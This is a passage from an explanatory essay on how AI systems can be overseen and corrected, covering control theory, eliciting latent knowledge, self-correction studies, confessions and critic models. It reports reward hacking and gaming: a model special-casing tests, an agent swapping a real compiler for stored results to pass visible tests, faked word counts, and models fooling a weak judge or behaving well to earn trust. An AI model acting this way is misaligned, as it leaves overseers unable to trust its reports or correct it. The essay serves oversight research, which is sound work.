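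The accumulator is the internal model because it can hold a constant value without any input, just as the hill exerts a constant pull. If the disturbance rose and fell in a regular wave, the controller would need an oscillator of the same frequency. Francis and Wonham proved that a linear controller can remove the lasting error completely, and keep doing so when the car's characteristics change somewhat, only if it contains a copy of the dynamics that generate the disturbance.

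So the controller has to model the pattern of the disturbance, but it needs fairly little information about the car. The same settings may work for a range of weights and engines, as long as the control loop remains stable. The controller doesn't need to identify the cause of the disturbance either, since a steady headwind and a steady hill affect the car's speed in the same way. Language models are not linear systems, so for them this is only an analogy. But it is a reason not to assume that the thing a corrector must model is always the system it corrects.

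### Enough repairs to go round

Ashby had earlier proved a simpler limit, the law of requisite variety, which concerns how many different responses a regulator has. He set it out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Suppose the corrector in the table loses repair 3. It can still turn faults 1 and 2 into condition $b$, but fault 3 will end in $a$ or $c$. However it chooses between the two remaining repairs, it cannot bring all three faults to the same outcome.

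The law assumes, as the table does, that no single repair leads to the same outcome for two different faults. Anyone who knows the repair and the outcome can then work out the fault. The repair and the outcome together must therefore carry at least as much information as the fault does, so $H(D) \leq H(R) + H(Z)$, or

$$H(Z) \geq H(D) - H(R),$$

where $D$ is the disturbance, $R$ the response and $Z$ the outcome. In terms of plain counts, a corrector with 10 repairs that faces 1,000 faults can't reduce the number of different outcomes below 100.

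The assumption often fails for repairs, so the law is less of an obstacle than it seems for a small corrector in charge of a large AI system, which can go wrong in far more ways than the corrector can respond to. Restoring a backup returns a system to the same good condition after any of thousands of different faults, and checking a file against its original copy catches every possible edit. Repairs also combine, so 20 independent yes-or-no adjustments make over a million responses. A corrector that can write code or produce training examples has many responses available. Its difficulty is choosing a good one, which the law doesn't address. The law also doesn't require the corrector to be as complicated inside as the system it corrects.

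### Handling many kinds of error

Richens and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, prove something about what an agent must have learned in order to choose well across many tasks. Their agent acts in a world with a finite number of states, where action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with a fixed probability $P_{ss'}(a)$. The agent can see the current state, and some series of actions leads from any state to any other. It receives goals that consist of up to $n$ steps in a set order, or of a choice between such sequences. For each of these goals, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Anyone who can question such an agent can then recover an estimate $\hat P_{ss'}(a)$ of each probability from its choices, with an error of at most

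$$\left|\hat P_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,(1-P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The questioning works much like offering bets. Suppose a repair works 30% of the time. The questioner tells the agent to try it ten times and lets it win in one of two ways, with at most $r$ successes or with more than $r$. The agent has to declare by its first move which it is going for. A perfect agent goes for "more than $r$" when $r$ is 0, 1 or 2. It switches at $r = 3$, because there is a 65% chance of three or fewer successes. The questioner can infer from this switch at three in ten that the probability is around 0.3. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, which makes the estimate less exact. For $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 101$, the error is no more than about 0.07 according to the formula.

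In the case of correction, the agent is a corrector and the world is the AI system it works on. The probabilities describe how the system responds to each intervention, such as how often a new instruction stops it from storing test answers. If the theorem applies, a corrector that does well on a wide range of multi-step repairs has a behavioural model of the system, and this model can be extracted from the corrector's choices. This holds regardless of the corrector's design or training, even if its developers didn't intend to build a model into it.

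But the theorem doesn't apply to every corrector. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be perfect at goals it must reach with its next move and still reveal nothing definite about the probabilities. It only has to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely. A corrector that makes a single repair to each fault and hands the result to a test suite might be such an agent.

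Rare faults are another gap. For an event with a probability of 1%, the same $\delta$ and $n$ allow an error of about 1.5 percentage points, so a generally competent corrector could act as if the event never happens. This matters for behaviors like the special-casing in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was infrequent in normal use.

Other assumptions don't fit AI correction well. The agent has to be able to get back from every state, which rules out irreversible damage. The probabilities also have to stay fixed, but retraining a system may change how it responds to everything else. The guarantee about success is demanding too, but Richens and colleagues tested what happens without it, though only in a very small, randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals of every length, but the probabilities recovered from their choices were fairly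 accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and agents that can't see the whole state. An agent that chooses at random must still learn about its world, as long as $\delta$ is below one half. When part of the state is hidden, the result depends on what the goals concern. If they concern the real state of the world, the agent's choices still reveal the hidden probabilities, but if they concern only what the agent can observe, it may be optimal without knowing the hidden world at all. For a corrector of software, "the program is correct" is a goal of the first kind, and "the program passes the tests" is a goal of the second.

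None of these results requires causal knowledge. Richens and Everitt (2024) come closer in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, where they prove that an agent which keeps performing well under a large set of changes in its surroundings must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data. Anthropic's advice to watch for code comments that mention a specific test illustrates why prediction might not be enough. A corrector could detect much of the cheating by learning that such comments tend to accompany it. But this method would fail if the next version of the model cheated without leaving comments, and deleting the comments would not stop the cheating.

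A corrector that must handle new versions therefore needs to know what causes what. It may not need to look at the weights, though, because the relevant causes could be visible, such as repeated failures or tests with conflicting requirements.

### What the system knows and the overseer doesn't

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano worries instead that a corrector may be unable to tell whether an action needs correcting, which he calls the problem of informed oversight. Arbital's *Informed oversight* formalises this with an agent $A$ that proposes an action $y$ and an overseer $B$ that gives the action a reward $B(y)$. The overseer cares about the action's true value, $U(y)$. Training pushes $A$ towards actions with a high reward, so the rewards must be what Arbital calls an efficient estimate of $U(y)$ relative to $A$. Roughly, $A$ must not be able to tell where the overseer's rewards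 are too high.

Judging an agent's action can be hard even for a more intelligent overseer, because the agent knows how it arrived at the action and the overseer may not. An agent that multiplies two large prime numbers knows the factors of the result. A far more capable overseer who sees only the product may be unable to find them, and then can't score anything that depends on them. Similarly, suppose an agent that looks after a company's computers has worked out that a certain file will let an intruder in. If it downloads the file, the overseer sees an ordinary download. Giving the overseer everything the agent observed might not help, since the overseer could fail to draw the same conclusion from it.

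An obvious remedy is to let the overseer see the agent's thought processes as well as its action, but *Informed oversight* argues that the overseer would then have to understand something about the agent's mental architecture. This requirement is close to the claim that a machine must understand another machine to correct it, and unlike the good regulator theorem, it doesn't depend on a broad definition of "model".

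Christiano argues that an overseer must know what facts the agent knows, which is less than knowing how the agent works. For example, fitting a straight line to data by hand is much harder than running linear regression, the standard method for doing so, yet the fitted line probably doesn't "know" anything that its user doesn't. His general version of this requirement, *ascription universality*, is that the overseer must be better informed than any particular simpler computation, so that the agent knows nothing the overseer doesn't. It is unclear whether any overseer can meet this requirement.

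A good track record can replace some of this knowledge. People reasonably trust an expert whose claims have always turned out right, even if they can't follow the expert's reasoning. But the record alone can't show whether the claims are true in general or only where someone can check them. The simpler hypothesis is that they are true in general, which is probably correct for most sources but would be wrong for a system that behaves well in order to earn trust.

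Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, posed the difficulty as a concrete machine learning problem. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show after any series of actions. Another part searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to a person. Some of these actions keep the diamond safe, but others let a thief take it and leave a picture in front of the camera, which produces an identical video. The predictor may well represent the theft somewhere in its internal state, since it has to work out what happens in the vault to predict the video. The problem is how to get the predictor to report the theft.

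A natural approach is to train a *reporter* that reads the predictor's internal state and answers the question "Is the diamond still there?" People supply the right answers for cases they are sure about. Christiano and colleagues describe two quite different reporters that this training could produce. One translates what the predictor knows. The other works out what a person watching the video would believe:

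| What happens | Video shows | Translating reporter | Imitating reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it openly | Empty stand | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video | Diamond | No | Yes |

If people can label only the first two cases, both reporters get every training question right, so training gives no direct reason to prefer the translator. If the training data also includes fakes that people have seen through, the imitating reporter learns to answer as someone who can spot those fakes would, and it still gets better fakes wrong. Christiano and colleagues left the problem open.

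The overseer could learn that the diamond is gone without the predictor's help, by opening the vault, posting a guard or installing a second camera. Similarly, hidden tests expose a program full of stored answers without help from the model that wrote it. Christiano's argument is strongest where the AI system is the only practical source of the information, for example where it predicts consequences that no expert or instrument can yet confirm.

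Richens and colleagues suggest that their theorem could help here, because it offers a way to extract a capable agent's knowledge by questioning it. But the questioner has to set goals about the diamond itself. If the agent has learned to treat these as goals about the video, its choices will reveal only what it expects the camera to show. The theorem assumes that the agent is pursuing the intended goal, and nobody can yet check this in the vault example.

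So the theory supports a weaker requirement than the one in the strong form of the proposition. A corrector that must make many kinds of repair over several steps needs a model of how the system behaves. If harm doesn't show in the output, the corrector also needs access to the system's information about that harm, unless it can get the same facts elsewhere. Tools that read a system's internal activity are one attempt to provide this access, but a corrector that could get honest answers from the system wouldn't need them.

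## A model finding and fixing its own errors

An overseer may not know everything that the system it oversees knows. A model that checks its own work shouldn't have this problem, because it is both the overseer and the system. The usual method is a loop of prompts in which the model answers a question, reviews its answer and describes any mistakes, then answers again using the review. Researchers call this *intrinsic self-correction* when the model gets no external feedback. It is a form of output correction, since the model's weights don't change.

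### When a second look helps

A review can do harm as well as good. Suppose a model answers a fraction $a$ of questions correctly. On review, it turns a wrong answer into a right one with probability $c$, and a right answer into a wrong one with probability $f$. Its new accuracy is

$$a' = a(1-f) + (1-a)c,$$

where the first term counts the right answers that survive and the second counts the wrong answers that the review fixes. This is higher than $a$ only if $(1-a)c > af$, or

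$$\frac{c}{f} > \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

A model that is right half the time gains accuracy if $c$ is larger than $f$. At 80% accuracy, $c$ has to be more than four times $f$, and at 95% more than nineteen times. Strong models have few errors to fix and many right answers to lose, so revision lowers their accuracy unless it rarely changes a right answer.

Running more rounds doesn't avoid this. If $c$ and $f$ stayed the same in every round, accuracy would move towards $c/(c+f)$ from any starting point. With $c = 30\%$ and $f = 10\%$, that limit is 75%. A model that starts at 60% rises to 66% after one round, but one that starts at 80% falls to 78%. In practice the two rates change from round to round, since the model probably fixes the easiest errors first.

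### Early failures

By 2023, several groups had reported that language models improved a lot when they reviewed their own answers. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, noticed that some of these experiments had used an answer key to stop the loop as soon as the model's answer was right. They ran the loop with and without the key on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice common-sense questions (CommonSenseQA) and questions that require several facts (HotpotQA). The figures are percentages of right answers:

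| Model and test | First answer | With answer key | Without key, round 1 | Without key, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

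With the answer key, the model never reviews a right answer, so $f = 0$ and accuracy can't fall. Even random guessing would raise it. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so guessing among the untried options whenever an answer is marked wrong would fix half of the mistakes in two rounds. Starting from 75.8%, that would raise accuracy to about 88%, close to what GPT-3.5 achieved.

Without the answer key, no score improved. GPT-3.5 kept most of its mathematics answers, but its changes spoiled right answers more often than they fixed wrong ones. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct. They also suspected that asking for a review pushes a model towards a different answer, especially when the wrong options look plausible. GPT-4 was tested on only 200 questions per test (100 for HotpotQA), so its first drop in mathematics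 amounts to eight questions. But a later version, GPT-4-Turbo, also stayed below its first score with each of three differently worded review prompts.

Critiquing and revising answers also takes extra computation, which a user could use in other ways. When Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 criticise one another's mathematics answers for two rounds, using nine responses per question, the copies got 83.0% right. A majority vote among nine separate answers got 88.2%.

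Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, reviewed the literature up to May 2024 and sorted the positive results by what had helped the model. Some experiments used answer keys. Others let the model run its code or search the web, or fine-tuned it to correct its own errors. Some of the gains from Self-Refine, a well-known method, came from weak first answers, because the first prompt left out details that the review prompt supplied. When Huang and colleagues reran one of its tests, which asks for a text containing a list of given concepts, review raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they added the missing details to the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8%, and review lowered the score to 75.1%.

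Setting all these cases aside, Kamoi and colleagues found no convincing evidence that prompting alone lets a model correct itself in general tasks. The exceptions were tasks unusually well suited to self-correction, such as questions that ask for a list, where the model can check each item separately. Kamoi and colleagues identified feedback as the bottleneck. In terms of the four steps, the models failed more at detecting errors than at repairing them.

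### The same error in someone else's words

A model that misses an error may not know any better, or it may know better and fail to use what it knows. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separates these possibilities by showing a model the same error in two places. In one version the user's message contains the question and a wrong answer, for example that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the wrong answer appears at the start of the model's own reply, as if the model had just written it, and the model continues from there. Everything else is identical. The *blind spot* is the share of its success that a model loses when the error is its own:

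$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{right in the end} \mid \text{error in own reply})}{P(\text{right in the end} \mid \text{error in user's message})}.$$

A model that recovers from 60% of the errors in users' messages but only 15% of the same errors in its own replies has a blind spot of 75%, because its recovery rate falls by three quarters. Tsui tested 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering, using errors that ranged from trivial slips to faulty steps in long solutions. Their average blind spot was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the few closed models that allow this kind of test, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

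Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. With its reasoning mode off, one model, Qwen3-14B, reached the right answer 11.7% of the time without the added word and 86.8% with it, slightly better than with its reasoning mode on. "Wait" contains no information about the problem, so these models must already have had the ability to correct the errors.

Tsui traces the failure to training data. In the datasets that developers use to fine-tune ordinary chat models, the typical answer contains no words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "hold on", because people prefer polished answers. Examples written by reasoning models contain dozens. When Tsui fine-tuned a small Llama model on 5,306 examples from reasoning models, its blind spot shrank by 76%. More than 98% of these examples did not involve mathematics, but two of the three test sets did, so the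 model had probably learned a general habit of checking. These models were worse at correcting an answer if they had written it themselves.

As Tsui acknowledges, however, we can infer little about ordinary use from the size of the blind spot, because most of the errors were planted. When Tsui presented errors that models had really made as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. For the rest, a model may have lacked the knowledge to correct the error as well as the habit of doing so. Every item in the benchmark also contains an error, so the benchmark measures something like $c$ but not $f$. A model that second-guessed everything it wrote could do very well on it and still lose accuracy in use.

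### Training a model to check itself

One way to apply the formula is to train a model to raise $c$ and lower $f$. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called SCoRe. Before this training, when Gemini 1.5 Flash reviewed its answers to a set of competition mathematics problems, its accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4%, because it fixed about 10% of its wrong answers but spoiled 30% of its right ones.

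Kumar and colleagues first tried fine-tuning models on examples of successful corrections. The models mostly learned to change very little, and the corrections they did learn worked better on mistakes made before fine-tuning than on those made afterward. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the second answer didn't help much either. A model can earn the full reward by improving its first answer and then repeating it, which is easier to learn than correction.

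SCoRe blocks this shortcut in two stages. The first rewards a good second answer but keeps the first answer close to what the untrained model would have written, so the model can gain only by making changes. The second stage trains both answers and adds a bonus to the reward for the second one,

$$\text{bonus} = \alpha(r_2 - r_1),$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Fixing an error earns an extra $\alpha$, spoiling a right answer costs $\alpha$, and leaving the answer alone earns no bonus.

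After training, the model raised its accuracy from 60.0% to 64.4% by reviewing its own answers. It now corrected 14.5% of its wrong answers, up from about 10%, and changed just over 2% of its right answers to wrong ones, down from 30%. Training improved the net effect of a review by 15.6 percentage points, 14.4 of which came from spoiling fewer right answers. The model needed no external feedback when it answered the test questions, but during training it had received feedback from an automatic check that compared every answer with the correct one.

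Reasoning models have since made this kind of special training less important. Developers use reinforcement learning to train them to write out long reasoning before they answer, usually rewarding a correct final answer. A model that notices a mistake in its reasoning and goes back earns more reward than one that carries on, so models learn to check their work without separate training. Tsui found that reasoning models had almost no blind spot, and some did slightly better on errors in their own replies than on those in a user's message.

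However, a model rewarded for its final answer can reach the right one by bad reasoning. Such a reward also doesn't work for proofs, which have no final answer to compare. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, found that models trained with such rewards often accepted wrong proofs, even ones with obvious flaws. So they trained a *verifier*, a language model that reads a proof, lists its problems and scores it 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). Mathematicians had scored a sample of proofs, and the verifier's reward depended on how close its scores were to theirs.

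This still let a verifier give a bad proof the right score and justify it with flaws that didn't exist. To prevent that, Shao and colleagues trained a second checker, which they call a meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed problems are real and whether they justify the score. When the reward included the meta-verifier's rating, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, as judged by the meta-verifier itself, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before.

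The model that wrote the proofs had the familiar trouble. It could use the verifier's criticism to improve a proof, but when it had to assess its own work, it tended to call a proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore had it write a proof followed by a self-assessment, and rewarded both:

$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{assessment}}.$$

The second part is high only if the model's score for its own proof matches the verifier's and the problems it lists are real. A model that rates a worthless proof as perfect gets 0, while one that reports the fatal flaw gets 0.24. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment gets 1, so the best strategy is to find and fix the flaws before submitting the proof.

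The final model wrote and checked its own proofs. For the hardest problems, it started with 64 proofs, reviewed each one 64 times and revised the best ones, stopping when a proof passed all 64 reviews or after 16 rounds. Human experts graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. When it failed to solve a problem, it could usually identify what was wrong with its proof, which helps people decide whether to rely on the answer.

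So a model can learn to correct its own proofs very well, though this one learned partly from mathematicians, who provided the first scores for both proofs and analyses. In the last two rounds of training, repeated checks by the verifier and meta-verifier replaced the human scores entirely. Shao and colleagues report that these automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement.

### What newer models gain from a review

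Even the plain loop of prompts now works better than it did in 2023. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tried it on five models and found that, taking the models together, a review improved results on every test. They report how often answers changed in each direction, from which $c$ and $f$ follow. The table shows four cases, with the value of $c$ that each model needed to break even:

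| Model and test | Accuracy before | $f$ | $c$ needed | $c$ | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, logic formulas | 34.6% | 6% | 3% | 50% | 65.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple-choice puzzles | 35.0% | 38% | 20% | 20% | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, Humanity's Last Exam | 13.5% | 63% | 10% | 17% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, multiple-choice puzzles | 84.0% | 3% | 18% | 25% | 85.1% |

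The logic task asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a formula. Finding them can be very hard, but checking them only means putting them into the formula. A review removed about two thirds of the errors on this task, averaged over the five models, and almost never made a right answer wrong. On the puzzles, models gained more from a review when the answer was easier to verify. This measure is rough, because Stav and colleagues had other language models rate how verifiable each type of puzzle was. Models also gained more on puzzles that needed more reasoning, though this link was a little weaker.

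DeepSeek V3.1 improved its score on the very hard exam even though it abandoned 63% of its right answers. It gained only because it had so few right answers to lose, and a model that abandoned the same share at 80% accuracy would end up far less accurate. Claude Haiku 4.5 also revised too readily in the word game Codenames, where it replaced its clue in about 99% of turns and scored worse as a result.

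Stav and colleagues compared reviewed answers with single first answers, so their results don't show whether a review beats a majority vote that uses the same amount of compute. They also left out programming, where self-correction matters most in practice. A coding agent can run its program and read the error messages between attempts, so its self-correction is rarely intrinsic, but the feedback is only as good as the tests. In the compiler case from *SpecBench*, the search replaced a genuine compiler with a table of stored results, which counted as a correction under the tests the agent could see.

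### How far a model can learn from its own judgement

A model's judgement of its own answers can also serve as training data. The model answers each question many times and rates the answers, and its developers then fine-tune it on those that it rated highly. This would be system correction without any outside help. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much it can achieve with the *generation-verification gap*:

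$$\text{gap} = (\text{accuracy of the answers kept}) - (\text{accuracy of all answers}).$$

Suppose 60 of a model's 100 answers are right, and when it checks them, it accepts 50 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. Of the 70 answers it keeps, 71% are right, compared with 60% of the original 100, so the gap is 11 points. If it accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero, however many of the original answers were right.

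The gap sets a limit because fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate the answers it kept, and the model then generally does about as well as those answers. Filtering can make a right answer more common, but it can't supply one that the model never gives. In the experiments, some models exceeded this limit in the first round, but only because they had learned to put their answers in the required format.

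Song and colleagues repeated the process on mathematics problems with models of 7 to 72 billion weights. The gap fell nearly to zero within two or three rounds, about as fast for large models as for small ones. The answers also became less varied. Given many attempts at a question, the later models were less likely than the originals to get it right even once, perhaps because their own filtering had wrongly removed rare right answers.

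The ceiling also depends on the task in ways that the theory of computation doesn't predict. Checking a solution to a small Sudoku puzzle is far easier than finding one, but most models couldn't check reliably and so had no useful gap. Among the Qwen-2 models, only the largest had one, and filtering raised its accuracy from about 9% to 26%. On trivia questions, the gap stayed below one point for every Qwen-2 model. Song and colleagues reasoned that a model either has learned a fact or hasn't, so rechecking its answer doesn't help.

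*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) complicates that explanation. The researchers taught models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them throughout training. The models could tell a true statement from a false one before they could produce the fact. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 showed the same pattern with real data such as old basketball scores. But in most of these tests, the researchers supplied the answers to be judged. A model's own wrong answers are the ones it finds most plausible, so they are presumably harder to reject. The researchers also found that a model which had learned an updated fact gave only the new answer when asked but still accepted the old one as correct, so it would be a poor judge of outdated answers.

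All these limits apply to a model that gets no new information. More checking can help it correct more errors, as in DeepSeekMath-V2, where many reviews together caught errors that a single review missed. Running a program or looking something up can help further, because the result comes from outside the model.

### Rewarding a model for reporting its misconduct

The errors discussed so far were unintentional. When a model cheats on purpose, it may already have the information needed to identify what is wrong with its answer, and the problem is getting it to report this. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to do so by having the model write a second output after its main answer. This output lists the instructions the model should have followed, states whether it followed each one and mentions any doubts. A separate judge model scores this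 confession for honesty alone, and nothing in it affects the reward for the main answer. A model that has cheated on a test therefore keeps whatever reward the cheating earned and gets more for admitting it. Boaz Barak and three colleagues at OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026), compare this to an anonymous tip line where wrongdoers can turn themselves in without giving up their gains.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model couldn't easily count words, so it wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence whether or not the number was right. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

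OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and ran it on tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of cases. The share of its misbehaviour that it failed to confess depends on how often it misbehaved, and would be about 9% if it misbehaved in half of all cases but 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them. OpenAI says that nearly all the missed confessions came from real confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. Confession therefore has the same weakness as self-review, because a model can't report an error it hasn't detected.

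Another experiment used a deliberately weak judge for both outputs. The model learned to fool the judge with its main answers, which became less accurate. But its confessions became more accurate until it admitted nearly every violation, apparently because confessing was the easiest way to earn the second reward. The training seems to matter, because models describe themselves poorly by default. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models' direct predictions of their own behaviour barely correlated with what they did (0.04 on average), and they understated their harmful behaviour.

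OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and says that confessions reveal bad behaviour without preventing it. Confessions are also harder to check when they report no problems. If a model admits that it edited a test file, the judge can look for the edit, but if it reports that everything is fine, the judge has to examine the whole answer, which is as hard as it was without the confession. The LessWrong discussion *being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* includes this objection. It grants that confessions may reveal things a person would have missed, as long as models are bad at predicting which false statements will go undetected. A model that was good at this could earn the full reward by admitting only what the judge would have found anyway, much like the reporter in the vault example that learned to say what a person watching the video would believe.

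## A second model as reviewer

A second model can catch some of the errors that a model misses in its own work, even if the second is an exact copy of the first. The copy sees the answer in someone else's message, and in Tsui's experiments that was often enough for a model to catch an error it had missed in its own output. Developers can also reward the reviewer for finding errors, train it only for that task, let it run the code, or give it documents that the first model didn't have.

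A reviewer that is a copy of the writer has the same weights, so if the writer has learned something false about a software library, the reviewer has learned it too. A model from another developer has different weights, but its training probably included much of the same web text. The value of a second model therefore depends on how often it misses the writer's errors, as well as on how many errors it finds in general.

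### Spotting a flaw and stating it

At OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to summarise what a passage says about a given topic and to criticise such summaries. They then paid people to look for flaws in summaries, either alone or with eight criticisms from the model. In some summaries, the writer had planted a flaw and tried to hide it. People found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the model's help. The people who had planted the flaws judged 71% of the criticisms valid with the model's help and 73% without it, which suggests that people did not simply accept whatever the model suggested.

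Saunders and colleagues also tested whether the model could state all the flaws it could detect. For each question, they took two answers from the model and chose between them in two ways. In the first, they asked the model whether each answer had a flaw and kept the one with the lower probability of "yes". In the second, the model criticised both answers, a person rated how serious each criticism was, and they kept the answer with the less serious criticism. If the model can state every flaw it detects, the second method should work at least as well as the first.

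It worked less well for summaries, and larger models did not narrow the difference. The criticisms did better on two simpler tasks, adding six-digit numbers and answering multiple-choice questions about a text. The difference depends on the task, and Saunders and colleagues suggest an innocent explanation for part of it. The model may recognise the style of a writer whose summaries tend to be poor, and so predict a flaw without finding one.

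A reviewer that can only give a probability of error is useful for choosing between answers, but much less useful to a person deciding whether an answer is actually wrong, because it doesn't identify a specific claim to check.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) moved from summaries to code, training a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to comment on code written by ChatGPT. Most natural examples would have been hard to train on because nobody knew for certain what was wrong with them. So contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one as if they had found it in a review. They also checked that an existing critic model missed the bug at least once in three attempts. Contractors then rated comments from several critics, and the researchers used these ratings to train CriticGPT by reinforcement learning.

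CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors who reviewed the same code. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. McAleese and colleagues think they caught fewer bugs mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and secondarily because they had gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries. On errors that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred the models' reviews to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated as flawless.

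CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, which can lead someone to change code that already worked. Longer reviews contained more real bugs and more invented ones, so the researchers could adjust the balance by changing how strongly they favoured long reviews. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments and deleted or edited them caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer invented ones.

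More recent critics learn partly from the results of their criticism. *RefCritic* (2025) rewards a critic when the model that receives its comments produces a better answer. Its two versions averaged 68 and 77 out of 100 on ProcessBench, a test of finding where a worked solution goes wrong, though their training used no labels for individual steps. *Critique-RL* (2025) trains the two abilities that Saunders and colleagues separated, one after the other. In one example, the critic could detect an error after the first stage of training, but it didn't add a suggestion that led to the right answer until after the second.

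For programming, *ExecuCritic* (2026) bases the critic's training on the results of running the code. The researchers sorted the remaining failures on 250 problems into seven types, and the critic reduced all seven. Mistakes in importing or calling software libraries fell most, by 34%. The method needs executable tests for every training problem, so it can't directly teach a critic to review work such as documentation. The researchers saw no reward hacking and think the link to test results may be the reason, but any gaps in the tests carry over to the critic.

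### When reviewers miss the same errors

If one reviewer misses some bugs, an obvious remedy is to add another. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 10% of bugs. If their misses are independent, both miss the same bug only 1% of the time. If each has a miss rate of $m$ and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$, the formula is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + \rho\, m(1-m).$$

With $m = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, this gives $0.01 + 0.5 \times 0.09 = 5.5\%$. The second reviewer catches a little under half of the bugs the first missed, instead of the nine tenths it would catch if their errors were uncorrelated. Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the joint miss rate, from 1% to 1.9%.

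The correlation is 0.5 if, for example, the two reviewers act as a single reviewer on a random half of the bugs and independently on the rest. The share of bugs that both miss is then $0.5 \times 10\% + 0.5 \times 1\% = 5.5\%$. Adding more reviewers that behave the same way can never bring the joint miss rate below 5%.

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. Some hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the programs vote, much as von Neumann's circuits did. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment on whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple missile-defence problem. After each program passed an acceptance test, Knight and Leveson ran all of them on a million random inputs.

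Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.07%. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on roughly 126 of the million inputs. This happened on 1,255 inputs, and on two of them eight programs failed at once.

The students had not copied from one another, but some parts of the problem were hard for many of them. For example, several programs compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are mathematically equivalent, but they can give different results when a computer rounds the numbers.

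This kind of correlation can arise even when the reviewers have nothing in common. Suppose one bug in ten is hard, and each reviewer misses 73% of the hard bugs and 3% of the easy ones. Each reviewer then misses 10% of all bugs. Even if their misses are independent for any given bug, both miss 5.4% of all bugs, nearly all of them hard. Choosing reviewers with different backgrounds helps only if different bugs are hard for them.

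Language models have more in common than those students did. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, two models choosing at random among the wrong ones would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture tended to make more similar errors. But larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers, so using a reviewer from another developer may help less than hoped.

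Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, deal with a complication in such comparisons. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Their measure of similarity therefore subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

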